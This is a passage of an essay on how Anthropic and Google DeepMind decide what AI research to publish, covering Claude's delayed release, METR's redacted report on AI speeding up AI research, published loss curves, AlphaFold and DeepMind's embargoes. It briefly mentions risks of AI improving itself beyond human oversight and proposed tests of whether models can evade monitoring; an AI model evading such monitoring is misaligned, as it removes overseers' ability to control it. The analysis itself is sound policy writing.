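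Anthropic has also made exceptions by publishing capabilities research. In September 2024 it published Contextual Retrieval, a technique that helps a model find the right passage in a large collection of documents. A model adds a short explanation of where each passage comes from before the passage is indexed. In Anthropic's tests, this cut failed searches by 49%. The technique counts as capabilities research because it makes AI systems better at a wide range of tasks. Publishing it probably did little to speed up the development of stronger models, which would justify an exception on safety grounds. But the technique also made Claude more useful to paying customers, and Anthropic could not have taught it to them while keeping it secret.

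### The first Claude, held back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun offering Claude to customers, saying that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

The delay became the best-known evidence that Anthropic would give something up for safety, largely because of *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In it, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner asked how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They treated the delay as a costly signal, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue while it held Claude back. They took it as a sign that the company wanted to avoid the hurried corner-cutting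 that followed ChatGPT's release.

They were less impressed by OpenAI. They thought its GPT-4 system card was a genuine attempt to signal caution, but that the rush set off by ChatGPT had overshadowed it. They also criticised Anthropic's signal as too easy to miss, since the company had explained the delay in the middle of a long document that few people would read.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out. According to *The New York Times*, Sam Altman complained to her that it seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work while praising a rival's. He told colleagues that he had reprimanded her and that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. He was particularly concerned because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the report as academic work on how the public can interpret the intentions of countries and companies. OpenAI's leaders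 then discussed whether to remove her.

On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman instead, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within a week, and Toner left the board. Altman had reportedly objected that a director's public criticism harmed OpenAI. That objection does not bear on whether Anthropic's delay was costly or did any good.

The delay has other possible explanations. Anthropic did not urgently need revenue, because it had raised $580 million in April 2022, mostly from people connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It was a year-old research company and may not have been ready to serve large numbers of customers. It may also not have known how much it was giving up, since even OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular. A decision is a costly signal only if the people making it expect to lose something by it. Anthropic also explained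 its restraint publicly only after the delay was over, so it had no public promise to break.

The best evidence for Anthropic's restraint is a conversation from before ChatGPT's release. The writer Gwern Branwen later recalled a long discussion of the matter with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in late October 2022. Branwen came away believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only its second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to raise the standard of publicly available models. Branwen wrote this down well after the conversation, but the account matches what Anthropic had done with Claude. It also suggests that Anthropic already planned to hold back, and didn't invent a flattering explanation after a competitor beat it to market.

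It is unclear whether the delay slowed the race. One observer gave about a 30% chance to the theory that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. There is no public proof of this. Another observer responded that building a model in secret speeds up competition less than demonstrating it publicly, and that releasing it speeds up competition the most. OpenAI also made its own decision to release ChatGPT. But if the theory is right, Anthropic gave up revenue by waiting and still helped to start the race.

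### Secrets within the company

Anthropic keeps some of its methods secret even from most of its staff. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023, Dario Amodei described improvements that Anthropic calls "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as buying more computing power. With a multiplier of 1.5, $100 million of computing achieves as much as $150 million would without it. Anthropic tells employees about a particular multiplier only if they need to know. A few people could leak all of the multipliers, and a larger number could leak only one. Amodei compared this to the way intelligence agencies divide up their secrets.

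Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some of these secrets were a few lines of code that could be worth $100 million. He said he was sure people were trying to steal such secrets and that they might be succeeding. He was mainly concerned about Chinese industrial espionage and wanted more help from the US government.

Both motives for keeping capabilities research private apply to such secrets. A method that saves Anthropic $100 million would save a competitor about as much, and the competitor could spend the money on a stronger model. Dividing up secrets prevents researchers from building on work they have never heard of, but ordinary technology companies do it anyway to protect their products. Choices that a purely commercial company would have avoided are better evidence of Anthropic's motives.

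### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

In 2023, Anthropic also aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". This caution is more likely to cost it money than holding back papers, because a company attracts customers by showing that its model is the best.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its competitors' models. In June, a month after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said it surpassed GPT-4o. Fortune (2024) saw the quick succession as a sign of intense competition between the companies to match one another's products.

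Some people felt that Anthropic had broken a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had understood from Amodei that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier. In 2025 a critic reported that a second early investor had the same understanding, and that Anthropic's leadership had given similar assurances to potential recruits. The critic argued that new Claude models routinely advanced the frontier, and that if Anthropic had changed its policy, it should at least say so.

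Some employees defended Anthropic privately, saying that staying behind the frontier was never an explicit commitment, only a description of the company's priorities at the time. Other defenders argued that Claude 3 hardly advanced the frontier. On most tests it was only slightly better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and it was worse than a newer version of GPT-4. They also pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, under which Anthropic's safeguards, not its position relative to competitors, determine whether it may build and release stronger models.

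The March 2023 essay partly supports the employees. In it, Anthropic wrote that the gap between Claude and the best public models was "smaller", which suggests that Claude was still slightly ahead. The essay also contains no promise to stay behind. The argument about Claude 3's test results is weaker, because Anthropic claimed the lead for its next model three months later. The Responsible Scaling Policy explains what the company did afterwards, but not why at least two well-informed people had believed something else. Amodei may have spoken carelessly or changed his mind, or they may have heard a firmer promise than he made.

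By 2024, Anthropic had largely given up the restraint that lost it customers, but it kept the secrecy that also protected its business. This is some evidence that competition influenced how it applied the rule. Giving up that restraint also made the secrecy less effective at slowing progress, because Anthropic was now advertising its results as its competitors did. Rethink Priorities had found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the development of similar models more than the published details of its training did.

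Anthropic can reply that it needs a frontier model for its safety research, and revenue to pay for one. It made the same argument in 2023, but as one side of a trade-off. It also still shows some restraint, since it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026.

### What Anthropic removes from its safety documents

By 2026 Anthropic was publishing much more about its safety work than in 2023. Besides research papers and system cards, it released a constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave, reports on the risks of its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. It removed some passages from the public versions of these documents, so it now had to decide what to withhold from safety documents as well as from capabilities research.

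Anthropic says on its roadmap page that it made the removals to protect sensitive intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. Its note does not specify which reason applies to each removal. The security reason is easy to accept, because one of the goals is to greatly strengthen the systems that protect its model weights, and a list of planned repairs would reveal present weaknesses. The intellectual property reason is openly commercial, although Anthropic may also think that the property would help others build stronger models.

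Anthropic gives the complete roadmap to all its full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. They can all compare it with the public version, and some of them might object if that version were misleading. The wide circulation also suggests that the removed passages are less sensitive than the compute multipliers, which Anthropic does not share with all its staff.

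The removals matter more when they affect the evidence for a conclusion about risk. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems can improve AI quickly enough, people may lose the ability to oversee the process. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

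METR called its access to Anthropic "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). It interviewed staff and saw measurements from both main stages of training, the computing power used for each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

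This applies the 2023 rule, in nearly the same words, to an outside safety investigation. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether a finding depended on that information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A company that wanted only to look good would have had little reason to let readers know where the gaps were. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, because they could not examine the evidence themselves.

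One difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is hard to explain by fear of helping competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

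Knowing that the estimate was 1.97 would not help a competitor train a model. At most, it would show how useful Anthropic found its own systems, something the company was already describing in general terms. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which was relevant to safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

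Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the removals as necessary to get any report at all. But he regretted the removal of the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that lawmakers could see the full report without Anthropic's competitors seeing it.

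Anthropic had begun to publish some measurements of its own before METR finished. In September 2026 it released figures on how much of its research AI was doing, how well it oversaw its AI agents, and how it divided its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also announced plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. They would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei had just called on the industry to slow down, and governments and the public needed some information about how fast the companies were moving to judge that proposal.

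### Kaplan's figures

In December 2026 Anthropic published a kind of data that AI companies normally keep secret. OpenAI had done so first, on November 22, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one unreleased model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the piece of text that actually comes next, so it falls as the predictions improve. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI had used this measure to forecast the model's performance but had withheld the computing power involved.

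Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as admitting that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

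The publication put pressure on Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspected that the full METR report contained the equivalent figures for Claude, though he had no inside information. On November 30, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish them.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published loss figures for the company's models since Claude 1. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) acknowledged that companies rarely share such data and said he was responding to OpenAI in kind. He also argued that loss would make a poor limit on its own, because it does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, when reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

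Kaplan compared loss with an overall score based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these values for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

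The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan found the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140 while their loss hardly changed. He worried that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. He preferred to combine a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

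Competitors can see from the figures how far Anthropic has come but not how it got there. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan released no weights, code or training methods, in keeping with the 2023 rule, but he did reveal that Anthropic had stronger models than the ones it sold. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, his charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest that Anthropic had released. In 2023 Anthropic had been wary of demonstrating such abilities for fear of speeding up the race, but Kaplan was now showing them in the hope of helping companies agree to slow down.

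If Calvin's suspicion was correct, Anthropic published in December some of what it had removed from METR's report in November. That would suggest the information was never very dangerous, or that its danger depended on what OpenAI disclosed. Once OpenAI had published its curve, Anthropic lost less by following and would have looked secretive if it had refused. Kaplan's explanation, that companies need shared measurements before they can agree on limits, is also plausible, and both reasons could have influenced the decision.

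Faisal also reports that in late November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks out of concern about AI improving itself. If that is accurate, the company gave up more by waiting than by publishing the curve, since its competitors could use the six weeks to catch up.

On the day Kaplan's post appeared, another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many had used far fewer operations. The limit is about 300 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. In 2023 Anthropic had guessed that the best models of the time used 50 times as much computing power as GPT-3, and it expected a further thousandfold increase over the next five years. On those figures, most of its 2026 models used at most six or seven times as much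 computing power as the best models of 2023, so much of the improvement since then must have come from better methods and data, which Anthropic still keeps secret.

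## DeepMind from journal papers to longer review, 2010 to 2026

DeepMind built its reputation on scientific papers, describing its best-known systems in journals such as *Nature*. In 2022 it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, ahead of Microsoft and Stanford, according to the European technology publication Sifted. It had little to lose by publishing, because it did not depend on selling AI to the public. Google had owned it since 2014, and it earned its money by providing services to other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and from outside contracts such as one with Britain's National Health Service.

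DeepMind was more selective about code. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) recalled that DeepMind never released the code for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, and gave outsiders only a collection of 100 games. Chess enthusiasts used the published description to write their own version, Leela Chess Zero. It was weaker at first, but another reader said it had since overtaken the original. DeepMind may have withheld the code to keep its software for its own later research. Safety and sales don't explain the decision well, since a chess program is not dangerous and DeepMind was not selling one.

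### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's most generous release was AlphaFold 2. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape from the sequence of molecules in the chain. In 2020 it easily won CASP, a blind test in which programs predict shapes that scientists have measured but not yet published.

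Before releasing AlphaFold, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity and human rights. Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, wrote that DeepMind had begun cautiously, worried about accidents and deliberate harm. It concluded from the discussions that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to harm people with proteins, because anyone who tried would still face many practical obstacles. Many experts argued that free access would do the most good. They advised DeepMind to judge future systems separately.

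DeepMind had considered leaving the predictions in which AlphaFold had little confidence out of its release. Biologists convinced it to include them with clear labels, so that users could decide when to trust a prediction and when to do an experiment.

DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee then endorsed the release. The committee met every two weeks to assess projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included ethicists, engineers and security experts. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature* with open-source code and set up a free public database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database began with human proteins and grew to more than 200 million structures. By September 2022, people from over 190 countries had used it, and DeepMind knew of no misuse.

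This is DeepMind's own account, written after the release had become a great success. Still, DeepMind identifies a specific safety question and whom it asked, and reports an answer that fits the decision. DeepMind also gave away something that drug companies would probably have paid for. The company later launched Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet drug company, to build on AlphaFold.

### The wait for Gopher and Chinchilla

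DeepMind was slower to publish its language models. It trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, over 920 hours in November and December 2020. It announced the model almost a year later, on December 8, 2021, in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021).

When it came, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) was detailed. It listed the number of layers, the learning rates and the share of the training text that came from each of six sources. An appendix described methods that had worked badly, which can save other teams expensive mistakes. The paper also estimated Gopher's carbon emissions at 380 tonnes and showed the calculation, including the training time and the power drawn by each chip. OpenAI refused to give an emissions figure for GPT-4 in 2023. DeepMind did not, however, release Gopher's weights.

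DeepMind spent some of the year testing Gopher on 152 tasks and studying its toxic and biased output. Part of the remaining time seems to have been the deliberate delay that Rethink Priorities had identified. A commercial motive is less likely here than in later cases, because DeepMind had no chatbot on sale. The delay may still have protected its lead in research.

DeepMind published a paper on its next important language model, Chinchilla, on March 29, 2022. How long it waited to publish is harder to determine. The researchers gave Chinchilla the same computing budget as Gopher, so they presumably trained it after Gopher and waited at most about 15 months. The wait was probably much shorter, because they first had to train more than 400 smaller models.

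The Chinchilla paper was more useful to a competitor than the Gopher paper because it explained how to get a better model for the same money. A developer with a fixed computing budget *C* must choose between a larger model and more training text. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens uses a budget of roughly 6*ND*, the approximation used earlier for GPT-3. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times the budget to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text.

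Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this used far too little text. They estimated the best balance in three ways. In the first, they trained models of many sizes for different lengths of time and noted which did best at each budget. In the second, they fixed the budget and varied the size. In the third, they fitted a formula for the loss:

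*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of text grows. All three methods found that the best *N* and *D* both rise roughly with the square root of *C*, so a developer with ten times the compute should use a model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text.

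DeepMind tested this rule by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Because it was smaller, it also needed less computing power to run. Another laboratory could apply the rule without DeepMind's code or weights.

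DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later told TIME that the company's internal ethics board had debated whether publishing this would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published anyway, partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know".

This is a good reason to publish if the people one fears already know the finding, and a weaker one otherwise. A few leading laboratories may have noticed the same thing, but the paper revealed it to everyone else, including the less scrupulous companies that had worried the board. Still, publishing gave competitors a large saving, which counts against the idea that DeepMind was already guarding its methods for commercial reasons.

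### Hassabis on "freeloaders"

The TIME interview appeared in January 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Hassabis urged competitors to be more careful and said that AI was close to producing tools that could seriously damage civilisation. He also expected DeepMind's approach to publishing to change. "We have to start thinking about the freeloaders," he said, meaning people who read others' research without contributing any. He said these included nation states but would not name them.

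Hassabis was complaining both about companies that take ideas and give nothing back and about hostile governments that take them. The companies' behaviour is unfair but not necessarily dangerous, whereas a hostile government may be a threat even if it publishes a great deal. Restricting publication would help with both problems, so it is unclear from the interview which mattered more to him. OpenAI did not yet fit his description of a freeloader very well, since it had published a detailed paper on GPT-3, but it fitted much better two months later, when it withheld the design of GPT-4.

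Hassabis already had doubts about openness in 2016, when he warned Elon Musk that open-source AI could be dangerous. That was long before DeepMind had a commercial rival in chatbots. His newer complaint, about people who read but do not contribute, has more to do with competition.

It was also unclear who would make the final decision on publication. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, chaired the review committee, and any disagreement went to the company's executives. Google had reportedly agreed to an independent ethics board when it bought DeepMind, but when asked whether the board existed, Hassabis said that it was "all confidential". In 2021 Alphabet had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a separate legal structure, so Alphabet could still decide what DeepMind published.

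### Google's decision of February 2023

Google restricted publication first in its other main AI group, the research division led by Jeff Dean. Dean had run the division rather like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. At a quarterly meeting in February 2023, he told staff that they would now share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. The Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023) reported this in May, citing two anonymous people who knew about the meeting.

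According to the Post, Dean said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The obvious example was the Transformer, a design for language models that Google researchers published in 2017 and that gave ChatGPT its "T".

This reason is commercial, and the rule fits it. Because the rule depended on a product launch, it would release a dangerous method once Google was selling it, and could hold back a harmless method indefinitely if no product ever used it. If Google had mainly feared misuse, it would have sorted papers by danger. Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google had laid off in January, described the change in a blog post as a shift from peacetime to wartime. In peacetime a company gains when the whole field grows, but in wartime it also has to consider how much its competitors gain.

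Publishing research on language models had become harder even before the meeting. Google's leaders had declared a "code red" in December 2022 in response to ChatGPT, and one former researcher said that getting a paper approved could require repeated, intense reviews with senior staff. Some researchers left because of the restrictions. Others feared that competitors would publish the same discoveries first, or that managers would use the reviews to bury awkward findings. They had in mind a 2020 study of the harms of large language models, whose authors included Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team.

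But many employees welcomed the decision. Those watching the meeting online responded with cheerful emoji, and one attendee told the Post that OpenAI had been "beating us at our own game". Google had also been losing researchers to startups, some of whom left because they were frustrated by how slowly it turned its inventions into products.

The report relies on unnamed sources, but they described an announcement made to a whole division, so many people could have contradicted their account. Google's spokesperson described the company's process for reviewing AI products to the Post and said responsible AI was a top priority, but did not address the question of papers.

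### The merger and the Gemini reports

Dean's announcement was for Google's own researchers, and DeepMind was still a separate unit. On April 20, 2023, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, the main AI team in Dean's division, and put Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI".

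The merger made DeepMind responsible for Gemini, the family of models with which Google meant to catch up with OpenAI, so DeepMind now had a product to protect. The first Gemini report, in December 2023, contained many test results but described the training data only in very general terms. It gave the number of parameters only for the two smallest versions, which could run on a phone. Two years earlier, DeepMind had published the full dimensions of its Gopher model and the make-up of its training text.

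In April 2025 Fortune reported that Google had published its safety document on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that a governance expert had called the document "meager".

Google was less frank about the gaps in the Gemini report than Ilya Sutskever had been about those in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, so its motive can only be inferred. Knowing a model's size is of some use to a competitor but of little use to a criminal. Competitors can learn much less about how to build a model from a safety document, so haste is a more likely explanation for publishing one late than a desire to protect trade secrets.

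### AlphaFold 3

On May 8, 2024, *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, which could predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. The journal published the paper without the code. Biologists had expected DeepMind to treat them better than its commercial competitors, and many were angry.

| | AlphaFold 2, from 2021 | AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | AlphaFold 3, from November 2024 |
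|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Open source | Pseudocode, an outline of the steps | Available for non-commercial use |
| Weights | Released | Withheld | Available to approved applicants |
| Online use | Free tool and public database | Free server, ten predictions a day, non-commercial use only | Server still available |

Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, repeatedly asked for the code but never received it. He and other scientists then wrote an open letter to the journal, which Retraction Watch quoted. They argued that ten predictions a day were too few to check the paper's claims, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. Even then, they said, nobody could be sure that the copy matched the original. More than 1,000 scientists signed the letter, according to GEN, a biotechnology news publication.

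The letter objected to *Nature*'s conduct as much as DeepMind's. The journal's rules generally required authors to make code available, and the signatories thought it had made an exception for a famous company. *Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepted restrictions after considering matters such as biosecurity, and then asked for alternatives such as pseudocode.

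Some readers of Retraction Watch defended DeepMind, arguing that it was letting scientists use an expensive system for free when it could have kept everything secret and sold access. One reader preferred a paper with restrictions to no paper at all. This is a reasonable point about the journal's choice, because a company that must give up its code to publish may decide not to publish. But a paper in *Nature* also gives a company scientific prestige, and other scientists usually have to let people check their work in return.

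DeepMind's own assessment does not support withholding the code for safety reasons, although Skipper's mention of biosecurity suggests such a reason. On the day of the launch, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) reported in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that the company had consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from virology to national security. It had also compared AlphaFold 3 with other prediction tools and with public databases that already contained viral structures. Griffin and colleagues noted that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules and does not design new ones. They concluded that DeepMind could release it safely and that it did not materially increase the risk compared with other readily available tools.

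They used "release" to mean the server, which DeepMind could monitor. They were also planning a limited trial of screening users' requests, as practice for more dangerous models in future. So they could have argued, without contradicting themselves, that the server was safe and the code less so, but they did not.

An opinion article published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology noted that DeepMind had never given biosecurity as its reason for limiting access. It also pointed to AlphaMissense, a 2023 DeepMind model that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases. DeepMind had already released the code for that model while withholding other parts, which it said was to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications".

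The restrictions on the AlphaFold 3 server suggest a commercial motive. Users could not test new drug-like molecules, although the ability to do so was one of the paper's central claims. That ability was also the most valuable one to Isomorphic Labs, whose researchers had developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind. Safety could also explain this restriction, since the same kind of tool might help someone study poisons. But DeepMind also banned all commercial use, a restriction that has much more to do with protecting a business than with preventing poisoning.

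Within days of the letter, after more than 500 people had signed it, the AlphaFold 3 team promised to release the code and weights for academic use within six months. The team kept the promise but restricted access. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told other users on November 11 that the code was available for non-commercial use. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and approval took two or three days.

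DeepMind had already judged AlphaFold 3 safe, so it could give academics more access without reversing a safety decision. It kept the ban on commercial use. Few of DeepMind's decisions to withhold something are as easy to explain. The company protected Isomorphic's business and gave academics more access only when enough of them complained.

### The embargo reported in 2025

On April 1, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it much harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

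The most important new rule was a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that DeepMind considered "strategic". Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that researchers also needed several approvals before they could publish. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind delayed some papers for up to six months and refused to release others. Three former scientists told the *Financial Times* that the company was most reluctant to share work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look bad beside other models.

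Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats two of the newspaper's quotations. A current researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind "putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". A former researcher said the company had come to care more about products and less about publishing results "for the general public good".

DeepMind confirmed some of this in a statement to the *Financial Times*, saying it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to research. A person close to the company added that it still published hundreds of papers a year and was among the largest contributors to the main AI conferences. This person said the changes would help researchers, who had been frustrated at spending time on papers that the company later refused for strategic or competitive reasons.

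DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, and someone defending the company said that it refused some papers for competitive reasons. The length of the embargo, the number of approvals and the meaning of "strategic" come from staff whom the newspaper did not name, and DeepMind has not published the rules. The sources had first-hand knowledge, and several gave similar accounts, so the general picture is probably right. But researchers whose papers a company has blocked are likely to be annoyed, and the report does not show how many papers the embargo affected.

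DeepMind's answer about the number of papers is consistent with what its staff said. A company could publish hundreds of papers on biology, robotics and theory while holding back the ten that would most help a competitor, and its total would hardly change.

Six months was not especially long for DeepMind, which had waited nearly a year to announce Gopher. The 2025 embargo was different because it was a general rule for papers DeepMind considered strategic, and because Google now had a product competing with ChatGPT.

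Commercial interest explains the embargo better than fear of misuse. A method that helps people write malicious software is still dangerous six months later, unless defenders use the time to prepare. Six months is much more useful to a company that wants to use an idea in its next model first. A longer lead could also give a careful developer time for safety work, as Bostrom had argued. Hassabis has often worried publicly about careless competitors, so he may agree. But neither the staff nor the company's defenders gave time for safety work as the reason for the embargo.

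The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, told The Next Web that the new rules would stifle innovation. Small companies like hers had benefited from DeepMind's free research and would be hurt by its secrecy, so she has a direct interest but is also well placed to describe the harm.

### The papers that staff said DeepMind held back

The most serious claims in the *Financial Times* were about two papers. Researchers said that DeepMind had held back one showing weaknesses in Google's own models and another showing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

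The first paper found Gemini less capable or less safe than its competitors, particularly GPT-4. If the story is true, safety cannot justify withholding the paper. People who choose between models need to know which is safer, and an attacker would learn little from a general comparison. The likely motive was to protect Gemini's reputation. Internal reviewers sometimes reject papers for poor methods, which would be an innocent explanation, but the public cannot read this one to judge. The newspaper attributed the story to a single current employee, so it is much less certain than the existence of the new policy.

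The second paper described a vulnerability in ChatGPT. Google had a commercial reason to publish it, because it would have embarrassed the company's main competitor. But the same employee said DeepMind feared that the paper would look like a hostile act and that OpenAI would respond in kind. Each company has researchers who could look for faults in the other's products, and both might prefer a truce. A truce would leave the public worse off, because competitors are among the few with the skill and money to find these faults.

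The person close to DeepMind denied that the lab blocked papers about security flaws. This person said it routinely published such work under a policy of responsible disclosure, which means first telling the affected company and giving it time to fix the problem. That is a good safety reason to delay a paper, but not to withhold it permanently.

The public record partly supports DeepMind. In November 2023, researchers from DeepMind and several universities published a way to make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data, about 90 days after telling OpenAI about it. So DeepMind did not have a general ban on exposing ChatGPT's flaws at that time. It could still have blocked a different paper later, or considered a paper delayed for disclosure when the researchers who wrote it thought it had been suppressed.

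### Staff and strategy in 2026

Tighter publication rules could hurt DeepMind if researchers leave because of them. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a company that collects data on AI talent. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers noted that departures had increased at about the time DeepMind tightened its rules, and thought the rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

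The rules were probably not the main reason researchers left, given where they went. A researcher who mainly wanted to publish new training methods would be unlikely to go to Anthropic, which generally keeps such work private. Pay, shares in a fast-growing company and the chance to work on the strongest models are more likely reasons. But if DeepMind no longer let its researchers publish freely, they had one less reason to turn down such offers.

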